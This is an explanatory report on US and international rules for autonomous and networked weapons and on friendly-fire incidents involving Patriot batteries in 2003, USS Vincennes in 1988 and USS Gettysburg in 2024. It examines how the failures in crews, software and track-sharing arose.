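Moving from weapons free to weapons tight protects aircraft that the network has failed to identify, but not those it has wrongly identified as hostile, because the crew believes the condition for firing has been met. The same mistake can happen under weapons hold, since a crew keeps its right of self-defence and may fire if its screen shows a friendly aircraft as a missile diving towards it.

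"Weapons hold" is also different from "hold fire", an emergency order to stop an engagement. After a hold-fire order, crews must prevent missiles already in flight from reaching the target, if possible. This can correct a mistake only if someone notices it while the missile is still in the air.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy

The rules described so far apply regardless of how much of the work a machine does. The US Department of Defense addresses machine autonomy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

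The directive does not require a human to approve every shot, although people often read it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and never uses the phrase "human in the loop". The directive also does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the American mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. That is reasonable for a policy that must cover both a ship's gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts tanks, but it makes it hard for an outsider to show that a particular system involves too little human judgment.

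The directive is more specific about what designers must provide. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the system's technology and data sources. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

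An autonomous weapon normally also needs approval from senior officials at two points:

- **Before formal development**, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
- **Before fielding**, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The officials now want evidence that the controls and training work, a completed legal review, and a way of monitoring changes in the weapon's data inputs and surroundings.

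A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment can require both approvals again.

Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review. They include supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select equipment and not people as targets. This exemption matters a great deal for networks because it explicitly includes "networked defense", even where the weapon is some distance from the base it protects. An air-defence network in automatic mode can therefore avoid the senior review, although it still needs testing, training and legal review. The exemption seems to be meant mainly for defence against missiles and drones, but a crewed aircraft is also equipment, so a weapon that targets one could be exempt too.

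The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for keeping such waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous. Congress has since passed a law on notification of waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

### What has changed in 2026?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a quick rewrite. He asked what would protect American and allied personnel if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop (2026) reported the letter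 as a challenge to the "compressed" schedule.

The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the January 2023 edition remains the public text.

The memorandum also covers more than the directive. It calls for all AI in the national security agencies to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and correct it when necessary. It orders a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems, which could set rules for targeting software. The memorandum's accountability clause is about censorship, surveillance and civil liberties and does not specify who is accountable for a strike, although CSIS reads the memorandum as placing accountability at every level of command.

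Congress might settle more of this by law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would write the human judgment requirement and the review process into law, require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and set up a central record of failures and near misses. Both kinds of record would help an investigator trace a wrong label through a network. Liang noted that the House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and that the Senate text might not become law. The testing office that would have to check these systems also faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

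### Does the directive reach software that never fires?

On its plain wording, the directive mostly does not cover programs that only recommend targets. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and such a program looks like one of these. But the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people needed to use them. If a rocket battery cannot find its targets without Maven, Maven could count as part of the battery's weapon system.

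Even if that argument succeeded, a network in which a commander approves each target would not need senior review. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and semi-autonomous weapons do not need that review. Under this definition, software may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank those already selected and decide when to fire. Only the decision to select must stay with a person, so the network would be semi-autonomous at most. The design and testing rules would apply to its software, which would be a gain, but no senior official would have to ask whether the people approving targets knew enough to refuse one.

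The directive also leaves open what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as all tanks of one model. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is uncertain whether drones that search for the tanks one by one are still attacking the group that the operator selected.

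The invented strike on the truck raises the same difficulty with a single target. An operator had nominally selected the truck, and the definition doesn't require that the identification be recent or that the operator have seen the gap in the track. The definition also sets no limit on how many targets an operator may approve at once, so one click on a list of 50 named sites could qualify as 50 selections.

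British rules on military AI cover more software than the American ones. The defence ministry's Joint Service Publication 936 applies to AI across defence, including software that only gives advice, so an official can't avoid the rules by showing that a program can't fire a weapon. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the official wordings. The British publication calls for "appropriate human oversight", which is no more precise than the American wording, and related policy refers to meaningful human control through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles ask for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility.

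### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. A UN group of governmental experts has been working on a draft called the rolling text. The draft's 2025 versions described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks.

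"Integrated combination" could describe a network whose radar, software and launcher are miles apart, so the draft could cover systems spread across several machines. The condition about human intervention excludes most of today's networks, because a person approves the target. Of the weapons it does cover, the draft would prohibit those that forces cannot use lawfully and regulate the rest through human judgement and control suited to the context, with limits on target types and on how long and over what area a weapon may operate. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations.

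The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran through the night. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says that more than 100 states had pushed for a new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But all 128 parties have to agree, and just before 5 a.m. on 21 November they agreed only on a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be binding. The experts have two years to draw it up, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

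News reports described the outcome of the UN talks differently. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed American and Russian opposition for the lack of a treaty mandate, while The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) led with the new path towards a pact. Both accounts are fair, because states have agreed for the first time to write rules, but any one of them can still block the text, and its legal force is undecided. For now, the talks have added no new duty for anyone in a targeting chain.

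The declarations from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are broader but not legally binding. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in The Hague in 2023. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 countries endorsed and China did not. The blueprint covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems, and asks states to keep humans responsible and to carry out legal reviews, testing and training. Support had shrunk by the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, when 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

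### Regulate the weapon or the whole process?

Shortly before the Geneva conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* what an instrument on autonomous weapons would mean for algorithmic warfare more widely. If the instrument keeps to the draft definition, it will have little effect on a system like Maven, and there are good reasons to accept that limit.

Officials can apply a rule on weapons by asking whether a system can pick and attack a target by itself. A rule covering everything that contributes to a strike would include maps, weather forecasts and translation programs. The wording proposed by CSIS, which refers to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, comes close to this. Wider rules would also affect intelligence databases, which governments guard closely, and diplomats have needed 13 years just to agree to start writing rules about weapons. The law of war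 already applies to every attack, whatever software helped to plan it. Some targeting software also protects civilians, for instance by warning staff that a site is on the no-strike list. Requiring two rounds of senior approval for every substantial change to such a program would delay corrections reaching its users.

An army can comply with a rule that covers only weapons without improving its targeting decisions. Adding an approval button to an autonomous system, for example, can move it into the semi-autonomous category and exempt it from the American senior review. Just Security expects more pressure on these definitions as individual weapons become parts of a mesh of connected platforms and the autonomy no longer lies mainly in the weapon.

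Rules for the whole process are practical, because the joint targeting cycle is already a set of them. It assigns checks from the commander's first guidance to the damage report, but it has no equivalent standard for the software that now does part of the checking. Such a standard could apply to any program that identifies an object, carries that identification forward or ranks targets for attack. It would cover the fusion software that merged the two trucks, but not weather forecasting software.

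The two approaches suit different kinds of rule. A ban needs the narrow definition, because states will not give up a class of systems unless they know what it includes. Duties to test software, record its changes and show the age of its data can cover more systems, because including a harmless program by mistake only adds some work. In the truck case, the senior reviewers would have had no autonomous weapon to review. Under a duty to test the fusion software, engineers would have had to measure how often it gives an old label to a new vehicle, and the operator could have learned that rate in training.

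## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

In the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. Several inquiries followed, but people who have studied the incidents still disagree about how much to blame the crews, the software and the connections between units.

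A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at radar screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. His early studies suggested that this logic was too "brittle" for the crowded lower sky, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after Patriot used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

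In 2003 Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The danger to friendly pilots was that a battery would mistake their aircraft for missiles.

### The Tornado

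Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot radar was tracking it, and the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile because its descent fitted the computer's criteria. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that these criteria were very broad because they drew on many such missiles from around the world.

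The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired.

The battery could have used two forms of IFF to identify the Tornado. Its equipment for encrypted Mode 4 was working, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because the aircraft's IFF had lost power. The cockpit gave no warning of that kind of failure, and the British board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during its mission. The battery did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although an IFF set without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

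The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no data link to show them what other units were tracking. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

It also found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a decision time of under ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The crew might have had time for a second look at the track in a minute, but for little more than the IFF query in ten seconds.

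US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Even a weapons-hold order would have allowed a shot in self-defence.

### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to a Central Command statement relayed by Fox News. The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side mistook the battery for an enemy one.

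Much less is public about this incident, including how the software had classified the F-16 and how long either side had to act. In an unconfirmed account, StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, which would mean nobody was watching the screen.

The pilots also had poor information. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) quotes one who said after the incident, "We had no idea where the Patriots were". Pilots had no quick way to tell a battery that it was tracking a friendly aircraft. Some made frantic calls to AWACS, the airborne radar and control aircraft, to get a Patriot to break its lock, according to a history by Benjamin Lambeth quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Much like the crew that had fired on the Tornado, the F-16 pilot had an instrument indicating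 a threat and little time to find out whose it was.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could still prepare an engagement, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home. On 2 April he was flying back to his aircraft carrier past Karbala when a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command centre, which accepted the classification. Seconds later a battery nearer the front also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles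 Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all three groups of operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The centre then ordered two launches.

Hawley describes the order differently. In that account, the officer directing the air battle said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. In that mode, taking the launchers off standby allowed them to fire without a further order, and the first available one did. If Hawley is right, nobody deliberately chose to fire at that moment.

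Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, supports Hawley's version of the order. Riggs, a television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown, and his account of that night relies on unnamed sources. They said the screen showed a highly credible missile, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery's own position. An operator could have opened a tab showing the target's speed, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not fully reconstruct what the crew saw. Investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

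About 100 miles to the south, according to Riggs, another battery's screen showed the second F/A-18 in White's pair as a ballistic missile. Its officers were ordered to launch, but they had more time, examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's aircraft lost contact with the command centre and then saw 15 supposed missiles at once. Its officers had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

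### A missile that may not have existed

Central Command said that operators had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile, but its summary did not explain how. According to Hawley, the track was false and there was no ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The Patriot missile that the battery fired had its own seeker, which searched for the supposed target near the end of the missile's flight and found White's aircraft instead.

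In a 2004 paper, Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had long criticised Patriot's performance, offered what he called "an informed guess" about the mechanism. As Ding summarises it, pulses from Patriot radars that were close together and tracking the same aircraft could create false missile tracks. The published official findings do not confirm this, but it is consistent with Hawley's account of interference.

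Simple radar arithmetic shows how such a track could arise. A radar works out distance by timing the echo of its own pulse, and each microsecond of delay represents 150 metres. If it picks up a neighbour's pulse reflected from an aircraft and treats it as its own, it will place the aircraft at the wrong distance. Now suppose the timing of the two radars slips by six microseconds every second. The false object will seem to move 900 metres a second because of the slip alone. That is nearly three times the speed of sound, about as fast as the Iraqi missiles that crews were watching for. (The six microseconds are an invented figure.)

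There is much better evidence that Patriots produced false tracks of some kind. Riggs saw them in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers later said they had nearly hit a Navy F/A-18. An internal Army briefing reported that a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war, but that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

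If overlapping radars created the track near Karbala, the two batteries' matching reports were a common-cause failure. The crews treated the second report as confirmation of the first, but both may have come from the same interference.

### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and one probably successful. None of those missiles caused damage or loss of life. Crews did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where the system predicted they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

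Eighteen per cent of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. Ding gives 25 per cent by adding the F-16 incident to both the numerator and the denominator. The coalition flew about 41,000 flights, and Patriot shot down roughly one in every 20,000. The per-engagement and per-flight rates are both correct, but an operator about to fire needs to know what share of the targets the system engages are friendly. The Tornado was the only target that an American battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile.

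The Defense Science Board pointed out that with 41,000 flights and 60 fire units, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very rare error would then turn up. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, five million observations would produce five false alarms. Nine real missiles needed a response, so more than a third of the alarms would be false. A crew could have watched such a system classify aircraft correctly for weeks and still had good reason to doubt its next missile warning.

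The board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share a reliable common picture, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot was also largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust its software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

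The board recommended giving operators more control, but a crew that pauses to check a real ballistic missile may lose its chance to stop it. The board also suggested safe return corridors for aircraft, which would reduce the danger without slowing the crew.

### Crew, command or software?

Hawley puts much of the blame on how the Army prepared people to supervise automation. Hawley quotes a description of Patriot's culture as one that stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised set drills and moved to other jobs before they became expert. The Army's board of inquiry said the system was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

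Although this judgement of the training is harsh, Hawley does not mainly blame the crews. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley traces their failings to designers who automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the result. General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described that job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can do it reliably even with better training. Experiments on automation bias help to test this claim.

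The British inquiry listed the battery's isolation as one of eight contributory factors. Isolation helps explain the Tornado shootdown, but much less of the F/A-18 shootdown, because the batteries in that case could talk to their command centre and each report made the others seem more credible. Linking a battery to more Patriot radars would not have solved that problem. The crews needed a source that could be right when Patriot was wrong, such as an AWACS controller following White's flight home.

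McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), examines the Tornado incident at every level of command, from the battery to the combined headquarters in Qatar. It uses a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard, even when no part has broken. For each level, McCarthy asks what the people there should have prevented, what they knew and why their decisions made sense at the time.

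The battalion had knowingly let the battery operate without a data link because troops at Camp Doha needed protection from missiles. According to McCarthy, it could still have radioed the crew to narrow the missile criteria by hand. The air command, higher up, had set the approach to Ali Al Salem without allowing for the Patriots nearby, and its liaison officers at the land command did not prevent this. McCarthy took the facts mainly from the published British and Defense Science Board summaries, so some of what the thesis says about commanders' beliefs is inference, but it is still the clearest account of how many people outside the battery could have prevented the shot.

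Ding looks further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Patriot's developers followed a waterfall process, in which they fixed the requirements first, then designed and built the system, and left most user testing until the end, when changes were expensive. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers did not correct the fault and the Army did not include it in operator training. Ding argues that earlier advice from operators could have led to criteria that crews could adapt to the local threat.

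Two older theories offer different explanations. Normal-accident theory holds that complex systems with little slack will eventually fail in unexpected ways, and Ding accepts that it fits the false track near Karbala fairly well. High-reliability theory holds that careful, experienced organisations can prevent such failures. Ding doubts that more experience would have helped much, because operators had too little time and information to overrule the software. If Riggs's sources are right, the officers who held fire on the second F/A-18 are evidence against Ding's view, though they were also further from the supposed danger.

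Ding's theory explains well why a known fault went unfixed until the war, but it explains less about why a battery went into action without its communications equipment or why the Tornado's IFF was silent. If McCarthy is right that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand, the Army could have fixed that part of the problem without new software. Ding also relies heavily on Hawley for the Patriot case, so their agreement about the system's design is weaker evidence than it seems.

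### Which faults lay in the battery?

| Incident | In the battery | In the wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Missile criteria too broad; no Mode 1 codes; crew trained to fire early | No data link; silent IFF on the aircraft; approach route set without regard to the Patriots |
| F-16 | Radar locked on to a friendly aircraft | Pilots did not know where the batteries were and had no quick way to contact them |
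| F/A-18 | Computer in automatic mode; speed data unchecked | Ambiguous order from the command centre; no warning about the false tracks in Jordan; possible interference between radars |

The faults in a single battery cannot be fully separated from those in the network. The British board thought the missing data link might have made it harder for the Tornado battery to get its Mode 1 codes, and commanders above the battery could have ordered narrower criteria. Still, the distinction shows which faults a test of one battery could find. Engineers could have discovered the broad criteria by flying a friendly aircraft, with its IFF switched off, towards a single radar. They would have needed at least two radars to reproduce the false track that Postol describes. To expose the danger in "ready", they would have needed a battalion headquarters giving orders.

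After White's death the Air Force, which controlled air defence, barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again in that phase of the war, and no more ballistic missiles arrived to test the restriction. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a track. The Army also changed the training to include incidents like those of 2003. Yet Hawley reports that when soldiers tested upgraded software around 2006, they again lost tracks, matched them wrongly and shot down friendly aircraft in the exercise.

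## Why did USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg fire on the wrong aircraft?

At least one of the Patriot shootdowns in 2003 began with a false track, but in 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner despite having accurate radar data on it. In 2024 USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, fired at two American jets. The people on watch did not know that the equipment that should have marked the jets as friendly was faulty. Both ships used Aegis, the Navy's system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles to them. Both also shared tracks with other ships, and someone on those ships had reason to think the aircraft were harmless.

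### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, about 27 minutes late. It climbed steadily inside its 20-mile-wide airway, a little over three miles from the centre line. About seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from Vincennes hit it and killed all 290 people on board.

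Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published by the Department of Defense as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Aegis had recorded the radar tracks and many of the operators' keystrokes, so Fogarty's team could compare this data with the crew's memories. But the team could not recover the keystrokes of Captain Will Rogers and his two senior advisers, and no one had taped the ship's internal voice circuits, according to Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*. Accounts of what people told Rogers in those minutes therefore come mostly from memory.

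Task-force guidance required ships to identify every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label from the start. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, had the rule corrected afterwards.

At about 06:50 GMT, the operator in charge of identification announced a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner never sent that code. To query an aircraft, the operator had to place an electronic gate over it, and the gate did not follow the aircraft as it moved. Fogarty found that the operator had left the gate near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far, so the code could have come from a military aircraft parked at the airfield. The main computer never attached the code to the airliner, but the crew repeated it over the voice circuits. Someone then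 tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen.

An officer told Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers acknowledged this. The ship sent repeated warnings on the military and civilian emergency frequencies and got no reply. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilots were probably not listening to the civilian frequency because they were busy with the climb and air traffic control. Rogers had meant to fire at 20 miles but held back, partly because the aircraft was not emitting radar signals.

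Meanwhile one of the cruiser's two guns had jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the gunboats, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, Rogers began to hear that it was descending and picking up speed. The large screens could not show altitude, but the officer advising him on air defence had it on a small readout in front of him. According to Crist, the officer did not try to check it. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, when the airliner was above 12,000 feet and still climbing.

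### Which aircraft was 4474?

In 1988 ships shared their tracks over a radio network called Link 11. When a ship detected an aircraft, its computer gave the aircraft a track number and sent out the aircraft's position, altitude and identity under that number. When two ships detected the same aircraft, the system had to match their reports and keep one number. It could do this without human approval, and on 3 July it changed the airliner's number within two minutes of take-off. The sequence below comes from the Fogarty team's timeline.

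| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | Vincennes detects the airliner and reports it over the link as track 4474 |
| 06:48 | USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from Vincennes, reports the same aircraft as 4131, which becomes its number on both ships |
| 06:50 | Vincennes's crew identifies the aircraft as an F-14 |
| 06:51 | HMS Manchester, a British destroyer, joins the link and sends out 4474 as a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east |
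| 06:52 | An operator calls up 4474 for five seconds; 40 seconds later the system drops that track |
| About 06:53:45 | The spoken altitude reports to the captain stop matching the recorded data |
| 06:54:05 | The captain turns the firing key |

The airliner's first number was 4474, but anyone who typed in that number after 06:51 would have seen the altitude and speed of a friendly jet far away. Roberts identifies the jet as an A-6 Intruder, an attack aircraft from the carrier Forrestal, which was descending. In this account, which *Machine Failing* also relates, the crew asked about 4474 and several people truthfully reported a descent, but they were describing the wrong aircraft.

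Rogers has long argued for this explanation. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, tested it by comparing the altitudes, ranges and speeds that the crew remembered with those on the tapes, and found support for it. For example, the tapes show the airliner flying at about 380 knots, but two of the crew remembered 445 or 450, close to the 448 knots at which 4474 was flying when the operator called it up.

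Fogarty had rejected a mix-up between tracks on the link because no two aircraft shared the number 4131. But that does not answer Rogers's argument, which is about 4474, the airliner's earlier number, which another aircraft then carried.

Other parts of the timeline are harder to reconcile with the swap. The crew had already settled on an F-14 before Manchester sent out track 4474, so the swap cannot explain that label. When the operator called up 4474, it was at 11,900 feet, higher than the airliner. The system had dropped the track by 06:53:40 at the latest, just before the reports to the captain went wrong. The swap fits better with a few operators' memories of the descent beginning earlier, at 20 to 25 miles.

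The studies that support the swap explanation are also less independent than they look, because Dotterway interviewed Rogers for the thesis and Roberts supervised it. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article on the same question, concedes that parts of the case may never be fully answered. The tapes show that the number moved from one aircraft to another. It is unknown whether Rogers or his advisers ever acted on the wrong readout, because the team could not recover the keystrokes from their consoles.

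### Stress, or a misheard number?

Fogarty's explanation was psychological, and he called it "scenario fulfillment". Once the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14, he wrote, the petty officer who relayed track information appeared to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The petty officer used every gap on the circuit to warn that the aircraft was closing, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Three others on watch supported his belief that it was descending, though perhaps not independently.

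Roberts reports that a Navy medical team that spent three days with the crew was less sure. In a draft that Rogers later published, the team called it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would all misread their displays in the same way. In October 1988, psychologists from the American Psychological Association told Congress that stress and complex technology had clearly contributed to the mistake. They had read the official reports but, unlike the medical team, had not visited the ship.

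The Department of Defense report also contains a simpler possible explanation, which has received less attention. The petty officer may have called out only the range and been heard as giving the altitude, or he may have confused the two figures himself. The recorded data put the airliner at about 12,400 feet when it was 12 miles away, so "twelve" would have been roughly right for both. As it came closer, a count of "eleven, ten" would have sounded like a descent through 11,000 and 10,000 feet. The petty officer later remembered the missiles being launched when the aircraft was 10 miles away at 10,000 feet. The distance was right, but the aircraft was at 12,950 feet.

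This needs neither a second aircraft nor a shared delusion, but it leaves the remembered speeds unexplained.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been "pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since Rogers still had an unidentified aircraft flying straight at him and ignoring his warnings. Crowe wrote that the crew would probably have done the same even without the F-14 label. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if the Aegis data had been his only source of information.

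The crew's account also persisted after the shootdown. Hours later, the Vincennes crew was still reporting that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statement with Fogarty's findings.

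### What the Navy repaired after Vincennes

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy, and Crowe agreed. Crowe added that Aegis had worked as designed and that nobody had advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. Both men still recommended changes to the equipment. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested displaying the word "ascending" or "descending" as well.

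An engineer had asked for something similar more than a decade earlier. Ding recounts in *Machine Failing* that Matt Jaffe, who worked on Aegis for its manufacturer, RCA, in the mid-1970s, pushed for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe, who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems, recalled screaming at his boss about the indicator. Without it, operators had to subtract altitudes from different moments themselves.

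That repair would help a crew that had misread or misheard a number. But if the swap caused the error, the repair could have made things worse, because the display would have correctly shown track 4474 descending. The crew would have needed to know that 4474 now referred to a different aircraft. Ding argues that Aegis should at least have alerted operators when it changed a track number. Since nobody knows which error reached Rogers, the Navy had good reason to make both repairs.

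### Gettysburg takes two jets for cruise missiles

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The carrier's jets had just attacked the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected. As the jets returned, Gettysburg misidentified an F/A-18 as an anti-ship cruise missile and fired a missile at it. The jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it arrived. Rescuers later picked them up.

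A second F/A-18 was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the first jet explode and then another missile turn towards them. The pilot, with a hand on the ejection handle, lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

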